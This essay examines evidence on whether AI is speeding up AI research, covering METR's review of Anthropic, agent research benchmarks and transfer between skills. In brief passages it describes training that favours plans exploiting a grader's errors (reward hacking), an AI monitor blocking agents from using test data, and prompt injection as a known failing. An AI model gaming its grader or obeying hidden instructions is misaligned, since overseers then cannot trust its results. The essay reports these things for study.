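More computing power is the usual reason models improve, so METR checked whether Anthropic had begun to increase its training compute faster. It found that Anthropic had not, and is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration.

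Causes other than AI, such as Anthropic's growth, may also explain some of the acceleration. Brinsa reports that one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. METR thinks such factors played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. This estimate is a guess with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on it.

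The 80% is AI's share of the increase in speed, not its share of the research. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9, and AI contributed 80% of that, or about 0.72. Without AI's added help, the pace would be about 1.18 times the old one, so AI now multiplies the pace by about 1.9/1.18, or 1.6. The same calculation gives 1.2x at the low end of METR's range and 2.1x at the high end.

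This roughly matches the result of Kwa's method, which is 1.5x to 1.8x depending on how one treats larger training runs. The agreement is encouraging but loose, because Kwa compared 2026 with the time before coding agents, while METR's baseline includes most of 2025, when many researchers already had assistants. METR's factor therefore leaves out whatever help AI was already giving during the baseline period.

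The acceleration comes mainly from AI that assists people. Staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions were not the main source. METR concludes that AI cannot yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. But METR expects autonomous work to matter more soon, because researchers described early signs of it.

Brinsa reports one researcher's account of how AI helps. Coding up a single idea used to take people at Anthropic a day or two, so they left some experiments undone. With AI, they try far more ideas. Premise 2 describes this route from coding to research. The researcher still chooses the ideas, but testing one is now so much faster that she no longer has to choose as carefully.

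METR's 80%, however, covers everything Anthropic's staff do with AI, including reading, planning and data analysis, not just coding. The public version gives no breakdown by stage of model training. Coding probably accounts for a large part, since it takes so much of researchers' time and the tools are so good at it, but nobody outside the company can say how large.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might slow progress over the next twelve months. It examined training methods, data, and computing power for training and experiments, and saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck. If METR is right about computing power for experiments, chips limit progress at Anthropic less than Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic model implies. But METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it is not confident in its current view.

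### Slower trends elsewhere

Industry-wide data look less dramatic. Epoch AI's trend analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the best score on Epoch AI's index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. A later Epoch AI page, with data to 1 September 2026, shows the best score rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no sign of a second acceleration of that size.

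The first acceleration is a reason not to credit AI too quickly. Progress nearly doubled in speed when coding assistants were far weaker than they are now. The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length before they answer, an idea that people had developed. An equally large change in 2026 could also have come from a good idea, so the speed-up at Anthropic is not enough by itself to establish that AI caused it. METR also had interviews and internal records as evidence, but most of the records are secret.

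Anthropic can have accelerated suddenly even if the frontier advanced steadily. Suppose a company used to gain 8 points a year while the field's best score rose by 14, and it now gains 15. It has sped up 1.9 times, but it is only keeping pace with the field. Anthropic's slow early growth would have this effect, and METR lists that growth among the reasons its estimate of the acceleration might be too high. Epoch AI's index also relies on models that outsiders can test, so it would miss a gain that so far exists only inside a company.

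In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered in spring 2026 whether an acceleration driven by Anthropic had begun and concluded that it was too early to tell. In his figures, the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic about 10x throughout, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it, even though neither company had changed pace.

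Another popular measure, METR's time horizon, is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, about the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. In May, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar and that the tasks are confined to software. He also pointed to a graph by Ramez Naam, a technology writer, in which the same model is close to the existing trend on Epoch AI's broader index.

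Marcus wrote before the models behind METR's estimate existed, so the graph does not refute his argument. His point about software still holds, because a graph of software tasks cannot show whether skill at them carries over to the rest of research.

Naam returned to the subject in September with *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, in which he reads OpenAI's results on its real research tasks as flat. His reading counts against the view that better coding already amounts to better research, since OpenAI's models were improving quickly at coding over the same period. It doesn't directly conflict with METR's finding, which concerns a different company and a gain that came mainly from assisting people. An assistant can speed up its users without getting better at whole research tasks. But if Naam is right, the acceleration on well-specified tasks may be weak evidence of gains in overall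 research ability.

Some people who follow the subject closely were surprised that the speed-up was so large. thezvi notes that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up, because research usually gets harder as it advances and depends heavily on growth in computing power. Since the result went against the team's expectations, confirmation bias is unlikely to explain it.

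### Evidence that Anthropic withheld

Readers can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in training methods and details of the bottlenecks. METR could list the kinds of evidence it had seen but not describe their contents, and it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

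Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research.

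The safety argument has some force, since a detailed account of how to double the pace of AI research would help anyone trying to do it. The argument is also convenient for Anthropic, which sells these tools and was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Anthropic did not consistently exaggerate its progress. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2, the level that matters under its safety policy. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

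METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low.

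METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also admits that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism.

McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace of progress "in the coming weeks". The analysis would be most useful for assessing the objection if it broke down the speed-up by type of work, showing how much comes from faster coding and how much from help with choosing experiments and interpreting them.

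## Where strong coding and mathematics still fall short of research

Most of the speed-up METR found at Anthropic comes from AI that assists people. To do the research itself, an AI system would also need the skills that people still supply. In 2026 several teams tested whether models that excel at code and mathematics have those skills, and the results depended heavily on whether the task came with a way to check success.

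### Why training raises checkable skills fastest

Reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward for every attempt. Suppose a model attempts a programming task eight times and two of its programs pass the tests. Each pass gets a reward of 1 and each failure gets 0, so the average is 0.25. In a simple version of one common method, the training software subtracts that average from each reward, which leaves +0.75 for a pass and −0.25 for a failure. It then adjusts the model's weights to make the passing programs more likely and the others less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

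If the tests take ten seconds to run, a thousand computers could grade a million attempts in under three hours. In formal mathematics, a proof checker grades the attempts, and it is very hard to get an invalid proof past it.

There is no quick way to check whether a research question is worth asking. Someone has to carry out the project, which might take three months, and experts may still disagree afterward. A million attempts would take 250,000 years of project time. Each result would also be unreliable evidence about the idea behind it, because a project can fail through a bug or succeed by luck.

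Developers can use another language model to grade research plans instead, but training then favours plans that get high grades, whether or not they are good. Suppose each grade is the plan's true quality plus an error, and the two vary independently and by the same amount. In the simplest statistical model, only half of a top-scoring plan's advantage in grade then reflects better quality, on average. Training repeats this selection many times, so the model can end up writing plans that exploit the grader's errors.

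Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that training a model on its own output works better where a machine can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, than elsewhere. They rank the checks from formal proof checkers down to a model's evaluation of its own output, and report that stronger checks go with larger gains. The survey covers only published work, so it would miss a company that had privately found a good reward signal for training models to do research.

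Without a check, errors are also harder to notice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, includes many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. AI systems could therefore produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems spot, even if no system was trying to deceive anyone.

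### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that no program could grade. They took one question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

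One question was whether researchers can break down a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing its weights. The other concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical records, and can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy had dropped but not when the data had changed harmlessly.

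Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for its running costs, and further credits for GPUs. It reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. The team stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, provide things like login details, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who gave a prediction had wrongly expected the agent to get stuck on errors it could not resolve.

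The reviewers rejected both of the agent's papers, giving the one on personality a 2 and the one on tables a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agent's first ideas resembled their own early ones. The problems began when experiments gave disappointing results. For the tables paper, the agent tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within fourteen hours, and then argued that the kind of alarm it had been trying to build could not exist. The reviewer objected that a few failed attempts cannot establish that. For the personality paper, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

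The agent also sent its drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the authors later found. Its own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. Each time, the agent added caveats or narrowed its claims, and it never started over. It finished both projects with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Models may therefore be better at judging research than at doing it, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. One outside reviewing tool also recommended accepting early drafts. If models do turn out to be better at judging research, developers could use AI reviews as the missing reward, and research judgement might begin to improve as quickly as coding has.

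To check whether the agent software was the problem, the team repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. This agent found a real dataset, whereas Claude had relied mostly on artificial changes to the data. Its experiments were again too small to support a conclusion, and it made no new contribution. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

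Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. Members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A bigger limitation is that no person attempted either question in six days. The original research took much longer and used far more computing power, and conferences also reject most papers by people. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research.

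Some of the failures had little to do with judgement. Both papers ran over the page limit, and the agent ignored rules it had acknowledged days earlier. A program can check for mistakes like these, so developers could plausibly soon train agents to avoid them. It would be harder to train an agent to recognise when an experiment is too small to justify abandoning an idea.

### Ten training algorithms

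In another trial, the agents knew which score to improve but had to work out what to change. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the code of ten research projects, each with a different kind of training algorithm, and asked agents to improve the algorithm. The agent had four hours on one powerful GPU and could test its ideas on a quick, approximate measure. Chi and colleagues then ran its code from scratch for up to twelve hours and scored the result with a test the agent could not run.

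The project's original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. If the original result is b, the perfect result is x\* and the agent's result is x, an improvement scores

0.1 + 0.9 × (x − b)/(x\* − b)

with a logarithm applied first in one task. Six models, at various levels of reasoning effort, made 290 attempts. The average score was 0.166, and Claude Opus 5 did best with 0.250. In 124 attempts the score was below that of the original algorithm, though many of these missed it by a tiny margin.

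The averages look worse than they are, because a "perfect" score is often beyond what any researcher could reach. In one task, the original algorithm trains a small model that solves 12.7% of a set of programming problems, and an expert who doubled that would score only 0.23. Chi and colleagues had no human experts attempt the tasks, so we can't tell from these scores how agents compare with people.

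Agents scored higher when they changed how the model learns, for example by changing which errors training penalises, than when they adjusted only things like the length of training or the learning rate. Of the 263 submissions whose changes a language model could classify, the 122 that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226, against 0.126 for the other 141. Stronger models made such changes more often, so the changes may not explain the whole difference.

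The agents could change how the model learns, but they rarely tried at the lowest reasoning setting, where only 8% of submissions did so. At the highest setting, 64% did, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

Good engineering sometimes made new experiments possible. One task was to combine 72 versions of an image-recognition model into a single model. An agent rewrote the evaluation so that testing a combination took 0.38 seconds instead of about 190, then used the faster version to compare several ways of combining the models. On the agent's own test, the best methods reached about 70% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for the simple average that the project had used.

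*VibeTraining-Bench* (October 2026) is a more recent benchmark of this kind. It gives six agents, one of them powered by GPT-6 Astra, eight GPUs each to improve the same small model, and scores the results on hidden tests in areas such as coding and mathematics. The agents in both benchmarks have to find improvements but never have to decide whether the goal is worth pursuing.

### Automated researchers against people

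Claude Opus 4.8, whose papers the NeurIPS authors rejected, did far better in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). There it was given ten known failings of language models to mitigate, including agreeing with users who are wrong, inventing facts, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Researchers had already built public benchmarks for such failings.

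Five agents worked in parallel on each failing for up to 48 hours. Each agent read what the others had tried, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour on one GPU and received a score. It then posted the result for the other four and started again. Before each training run, a separate AI monitor read the code and blocked methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

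Each benchmark's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed. Raising a model from 60% to 70%, for example, closes a quarter of its gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares. For three benchmarks, that is the cube root of their product, so a method that gained nothing on any one benchmark scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

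The agents found methods that reduced all ten failings. The gains held on a benchmark the agents had never seen, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost all of a separate set of test conversations.

Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to propose methods to compare with the agents' methods. Each researcher had published on at least one of the failings, and each was given up to eight hours. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failings. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

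The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had no chance to see results and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 tries. With that many, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average even if all the methods were equally good. If chance typically moves a score by 2 points, the winner would look about 5 points better than it is. The results on the unseen benchmark and the larger models make it unlikely that luck explains the whole gain, since a lucky score on one test would not usually repeat on another.

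Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from the researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no clear difference. But both groups of agents had read the same literature, so they all began with a great deal of human thinking about what might work.

The method also worked on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an alignment test covering only the ten failings. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Two of the three researchers have ties to Anthropic, which makes both models.

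### Whether research judgement is a separate ability

The objection depends on whether a system can be very good at coding and mathematics but lack research judgement. Opus 4.8 seems to be such a system, at least on the two NeurIPS questions. It could run almost any experiment, but it drew bad conclusions from the results. When the same model had benchmarks to measure which results were good, it outperformed the proposals of experienced researchers.

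This comparison is suggestive, but the studies differed in other ways. Chen and colleagues used five agents that shared their results, and each experiment took half an hour. An agent working alone on an unfamiliar question might do badly even with a clear score to aim at.

Some evidence also suggests that judgement improves along with other skills. Kirgis and colleagues first ran Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning, and the resulting papers were so poor that the team did not send them to the authors. In the trial by Chi and colleagues, more reasoning led agents to attempt deeper changes. Developers largely use mathematics and code to train models to reason at length, and this training may also improve research judgement somewhat.

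"Research judgement" may cover several skills. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about where the agent went wrong. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame faulty logic or a tendency to stick to an early belief. The agent was reasonably good at proposing hypotheses but poor at deciding when to abandon them, so one skill may improve without the other.

### Replacing judgement with more experiments

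A defender of the objection can accept that judgement is separate from skill in coding and mathematics and still deny that AI needs much of it. A researcher has to choose her experiments carefully because she can run only a few. If AI makes experiments cheap enough, it can try hundreds of mediocre ideas and keep whatever works.

The arithmetic supports this reply when ideas are easy to test. Suppose an expert's ideas work 20% of the time and an agent's only 3% of the time. If the agent's ideas succeed or fail independently, its chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − 0.97ⁿ. That is 22% after eight tries, slightly better than the expert's chance with one idea, and 99% after 150.

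Costs in the study by Chen and colleagues were low enough for this to work. Each agent used about $4 of model time an hour, so running five agents for 48 hours cost at most $960, plus the GPUs. The agents could produce about 150 tested ideas for roughly the price of one untested idea from a researcher, which took eight hours and cost $1,200.

An unreliable check changes this calculation. Suppose 5% of useless methods pass by luck. Among 150 methods, four or five would work and about seven useless ones would pass with them, so most of the methods that passed would be useless. Someone would need judgement, or a better test, to tell them apart.

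Experiments that need a lot of compute are another obstacle. At half an hour each on one GPU, 150 training runs take 75 GPU-hours. If each idea needed a day on a thousand GPUs, 150 runs would take 3.6 million GPU-hours, and the agent would have to choose which ideas to test as carefully as a person does. The researcher with the 16-bit weights faced a small version of this problem, since she could not be sure a small model would reveal the faults of a large one. Chen and colleagues expect the same difficulty with failings that appear only after an agent has worked for days.

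The agent's ideas also have to differ from one another. On the problem of models that agree with mistaken users, 98% of the methods used the same basic approach of training the model on its own better answers. This happened to be a good approach, but if it had been a bad one, most of those attempts would probably have failed together.

Kirgis and colleagues' trial counts against the reply. Their agent ran hundreds of experiments and could have run more, but the extra experiments mostly added support for a weak conclusion. The agent had no score it could use to decide which result was worth another day of work.

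Much of the judgement in the successful study came from people before the agents started, when Chen and colleagues chose the failings and validated the benchmarks. They also found that gains did not carry over when agents worked against a single benchmark, so it mattered that someone had picked several different ones. The reply is still partly right, because people can set up benchmarks once and agents can then use them for hundreds of experiments. Researchers would still need judgement, but less often.

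How much this matters depends on how much of AI development can be scored reliably. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading companies requires open-ended research. If most of it is improving things that engineers can already measure, agents with poor judgement could still do much of it.

### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated researcher by March 2028 that could also set its own research questions.

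Even well-defined tasks often needed human help. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Open-ended research would often have uncertain outcomes, so the published success rates probably cover work that is easier to check.

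OpenAI also used Epoch AI's list of research tasks to sort the text its coding agents produce by type of work, and high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is weak evidence that agents are bad at planning, since a decision to drop a project may take one sentence while the code for it takes thousands of lines. But the small share does fit OpenAI's account that people keep those decisions for themselves.

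According to figures released in November, agents now finish 46% of the research tasks that staff delegate to them and that would take a person two to four hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they do so without human help. We cannot measure progress by comparing this figure with September's, which covered longer tasks and counted only successes.

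The November results also suggest that agents still fall short in coding as well as judgement. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models. Some of the work OpenAI's researchers still do is therefore difficult programming.

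## Whether coding and mathematics can improve without research ability

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote good code but did poor research on the two NeurIPS questions. That does not refute premise 3, which says that nobody can improve a system's coding and mathematics without also improving its research ability. A model that does poor research may still do better research than last year's model, possibly because its coding improved.

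### One factor behind most benchmark scores

Models that lead on one benchmark usually lead on many others. To measure how strong this pattern is, statisticians arrange the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and scale every column to the same spread. They then look for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, which they call the first principal component. If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, this single sum accounts for

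(1 + (K − 1)r)/K

of all the variation in the table. For twelve unrelated benchmarks that is 1/12, or about 8%. For twelve benchmarks with a correlation of 0.79, it is about 81%.

Real scores come close to the higher figure. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations (each is one model at one reasoning setting) on twelve benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component explained 79.4% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found one that explained almost 70%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a share of only about half, using a more varied set of benchmarks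 that includes tests of video and computer use.

Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into categories such as mathematics, coding and reasoning, then compared how models ranked on each pair of benchmarks. The median correlation between rankings was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore nearly as good a guide to its rank on a coding test as its rank on another coding test.

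There is much less evidence about machine learning research. Among the tests with the largest weights in Epoch AI's first component, WeirdML comes closest to measuring it. Models write programs to solve unusual machine learning problems. Its weight is 0.26, compared with 0.25 for the easier tiers of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. WeirdML scores thus rise with general capability about as much as coding and mathematics scores do. But WeirdML supplies the problem and grades the answer, so it is largely a coding test. Zhu's twelve benchmarks include no test of machine learning research. A test like the one the NeurIPS authors graded would be too slow and expensive to run on dozens of models.

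### What a correlation of 0.9 leaves open

Suppose someone ran such a test and found a correlation of 0.9 between coding and research ability. Coding scores would then explain 81% of the variance in research scores (0.9 squared), leaving 19% unexplained.

Even when only 19% of the variance is unexplained, predictions can be off by several points. If research scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the typical error in predicting a model's research score from its coding score is 10 × √0.19, or about 4.4 points. Two models with identical coding scores would typically differ in research by about 6 points. At a correlation of 0.68, the figure for benchmarks in different categories, 54% of the variance in rank is unexplained.

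Some of the unexplained 19% of the variance could be luck. On a research test with 200 questions, chance alone would move a score near 50% by about 3.5 points, which would account for about two thirds of that 19%. So we can't use the 19% to measure how far a developer could separate the two skills.

The explained 81% is no better as evidence that coding and research ability are inseparable. Suppose a model's coding score is T + c and its research score is T + j, where T is whatever newer models have more of, such as computing power and data, and c and j are unrelated skills. If T has a variance of 9 and c and j each have a variance of 1, the correlation between the two scores is 0.9, so each score explains 81% of the variance in the other. Yet the correlation would be zero among models with the same T, and a developer who raised only c would leave research ability unchanged.

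Correlations of this kind are especially likely among language models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that developers build each model to improve on earlier ones and train nearly all of them on overlapping data. Later models therefore tend to do better than early ones on all kinds of tasks. Developers also train towards well-known benchmarks.

Zhu tried to remove the effect of release dates from this pattern. In a three-factor version of the analysis, the first factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the data are compatible with anything from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33. The adjustment may also remove too much, because newer models really are better. One general factor still remained dominant, though several factors predicted a missing benchmark score slightly better than one overall average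 did.

Specialised training may weaken the general factor. In Krakauer's data, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. But the later group contains only four models, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

Epoch AI found a hint of specialisation too. After removing the general component, it found a second one, on which models scored higher the better they were at using computers and doing office tasks, and the worse they were at the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and GPT-5 scored lowest. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, where one underlying ability improves everything, from a "contingent" world, where developers improve each skill separately and the skills improve together only because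 customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both, but premise 3 would be true only in the deep one. Epoch AI took the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

Claude's earlier weakness had disappeared by October 2026, when three Claude models had perfect scores on a benchmark of graduate-level proofs. Anthropic may have trained them for mathematics, or their mathematical skill may have improved along with other abilities. More benchmark scores cannot show which explanation is right, so researchers need to change one skill deliberately and measure whether others change too.

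### Training on one subject and testing on another

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, ran this kind of experiment. They took Qwen3-14B-Base, a fairly small open model, and trained copies of it on mathematics problems alone. One copy learned by imitation, from a larger model's worked solutions. Another learned by reinforcement, with a reward whenever its final answer was right. Both saw the same problems, and the scores are percentages:

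| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

The reinforcement column supports the objection, because the model gained 11 points in programming even though its training included no programming problems. In the imitation column, the model became much better at mathematics and worse at programming, so improving at mathematics doesn't always improve other skills. Imitation also ruined the model's ability to follow instructions. Few people would want it as an assistant, but someone who wanted only a mathematics tool might not mind.

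The planning test is closer to research than the others, and scores on it rose under both methods. But a jump from 11% to over 65% is suspiciously large. The base model may have scored low simply because it didn't present its answers properly.

Other experiments raise the same doubt. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a small model trained solely to find counterexamples to false statements. Its score on general mathematics problems rose from 13% to 65%, and imitation alone raised it to 55%. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that another small model gained about 20 points in mathematics whether it was trained on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. The model had probably learned the mathematics from its original training data and become better at using it through practice at reasoning of any kind, since puzzles are unlikely to teach that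 much algebra.

In the same experiment, by contrast, skill at logic and puzzles barely improved unless the model trained on logic or puzzles themselves. So training on many subjects can improve a model's mathematics even if training on mathematics doesn't improve everything else, and the objection depends on transfer from mathematics to other subjects.

The most relevant result comes from *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), which compares rewards from a checker that knows the right answer with rewards from a reward model, a second AI model that predicts which answer people would prefer. Training on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics with a checker. But models trained with a checker soon stopped improving on open-ended tasks, which have no definite answer, whatever prompts were used.

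If research judgement resembles those open-ended tasks, a developer could keep improving a model's code and proofs by rewarding answers that can be checked, long after its judgement had stopped improving. These results are the best experimental evidence against premise 3, but they come from models with 3 to 8 billion weights and training runs of about a day on one GPU. The open-ended tasks were chat, which is quite different from deciding whether a failed experiment was large enough to be informative.

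Choosing the best of several candidate answers is a closer imitation of that decision. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) finds that training a model to choose among mathematical answers also made it better at choosing among programs, while training on programs helped little with mathematics. One suggested reason is that a buggy program can pass a few tests, which makes the reward for code less reliable than the reward for a numerical answer. Judging finished answers to problems with known solutions is still much easier than judging research, but this result suggests that training on mathematics might transfer to some kinds of judgement better than training on code does.

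A model can get better at coding through training that contains no coding. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by the same group, *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026). After practising long office jobs with many software tools and no programming tasks, a model solved 26.3% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a hard set of software repairs, up from 20.5%. Office work and software repair presumably both involve keeping track of a long task, checking one's own work and recovering from mistakes, all of which a six-day research project also requires.

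### Research skill as a by-product

Weston and Foerster make a more moderate claim than premise 3. They say general improvement gives frontier models some of the skills of a research collaborator "as a byproduct", but that skills improve further when developers target them. Their example is coding, which improved greatly after companies put a lot of effort into it. They argue for more spending on research skills, so they have a reason to stress what targeting adds.

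Early attempts to target research ability in training have produced modest gains. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on recordings of GPT-5 working on automatically generated research tasks. The model's score on MLGym, a collection of machine learning research tasks, rose by 1.8%. Adding recordings of the newer GPT-5.4 brought the total gain to 7.0%. The model also improved on another research benchmark, and few of the training tasks resembled the tests.

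The extra training helped, so some research skill does need its own training, at least in small models. But the training material came from GPT-5, a general model, and a newer general model produced better material. A rule against targeted training would not remove the research ability that models gain as a by-product of general training, which may be the larger part. In the trial of ten training algorithms described earlier, letting general models reason for longer roughly doubled their average score, though the two benchmarks are too different to compare directly.

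Research performance can also change without training. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that the same model can do far better or worse at machine learning engineering depending on its scaffold, the software that manages its tools and notes. The paper gives this as a reason to train the skill into the model directly, because a good scaffold improves only the agent that uses it. This also makes regulation harder, because a company could sell a coding model with unremarkable research scores and a customer could raise those scores by writing a better scaffold.

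### How developers train a theorem prover

Systems that only prove theorems test more directly whether mathematical ability can improve without research ability. A prover receives a formal statement and must write a proof that Lean's checker accepts. To prove that the square of an even number n is even, it might write n as 2k and then rewrite n² as 2(2k²), which completes the proof. If a step is wrong, Lean returns an error and shows what remains to be proved.

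Most open provers began as general language models. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Kimina Prover, Goedel Prover and DeepSeek Prover took general-purpose models and trained them further with reinforcement learning on formal proofs. *MathAdv* (2026) gives results for each stage of an older prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. Its base model solved 1.25% of the problems. Training it to imitate existing proofs raised that to 9.06%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 11.25%. Adding a search program that explores many partial proofs, and uses Lean to discard the ones that fail, raised it to 16.56%.

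The method is several years old. *LAMP* (2026) traces it to GPT-f, a language model that suggested single proof steps while a search program chose which ones to pursue. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by combining reinforcement learning with Lean.

The best systems now do far better. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems in the December 2025 Putnam competition, a famously hard contest for US and Canadian undergraduates, by the time the contest ended, and the other 4 within days. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports that the company's system had solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set of past Putnam problems, by August 2026. Each problem took about six hours and $74 on average, or roughly $50,000 for the whole set. These are the companies' own accounts,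 but Lean checks the proofs, so there is little room to exaggerate their correctness.

### Provers and general models on the same problems

General models have largely caught up. On 29 October, Aleph Prover, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 100% on Vals AI's *ProofBench v1.1* (2026), and several general models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, were at 99%. The leaderboard uses 100 private problems at graduate or advanced undergraduate level, according to Epoch AI, so 99% means one failure. Aleph Prover cost $9.35 per problem, about 17 times as much as Sonnet 5.5 at $0.56. With so many scores near the top, ProofBench can no longer show which system is better at harder problems.

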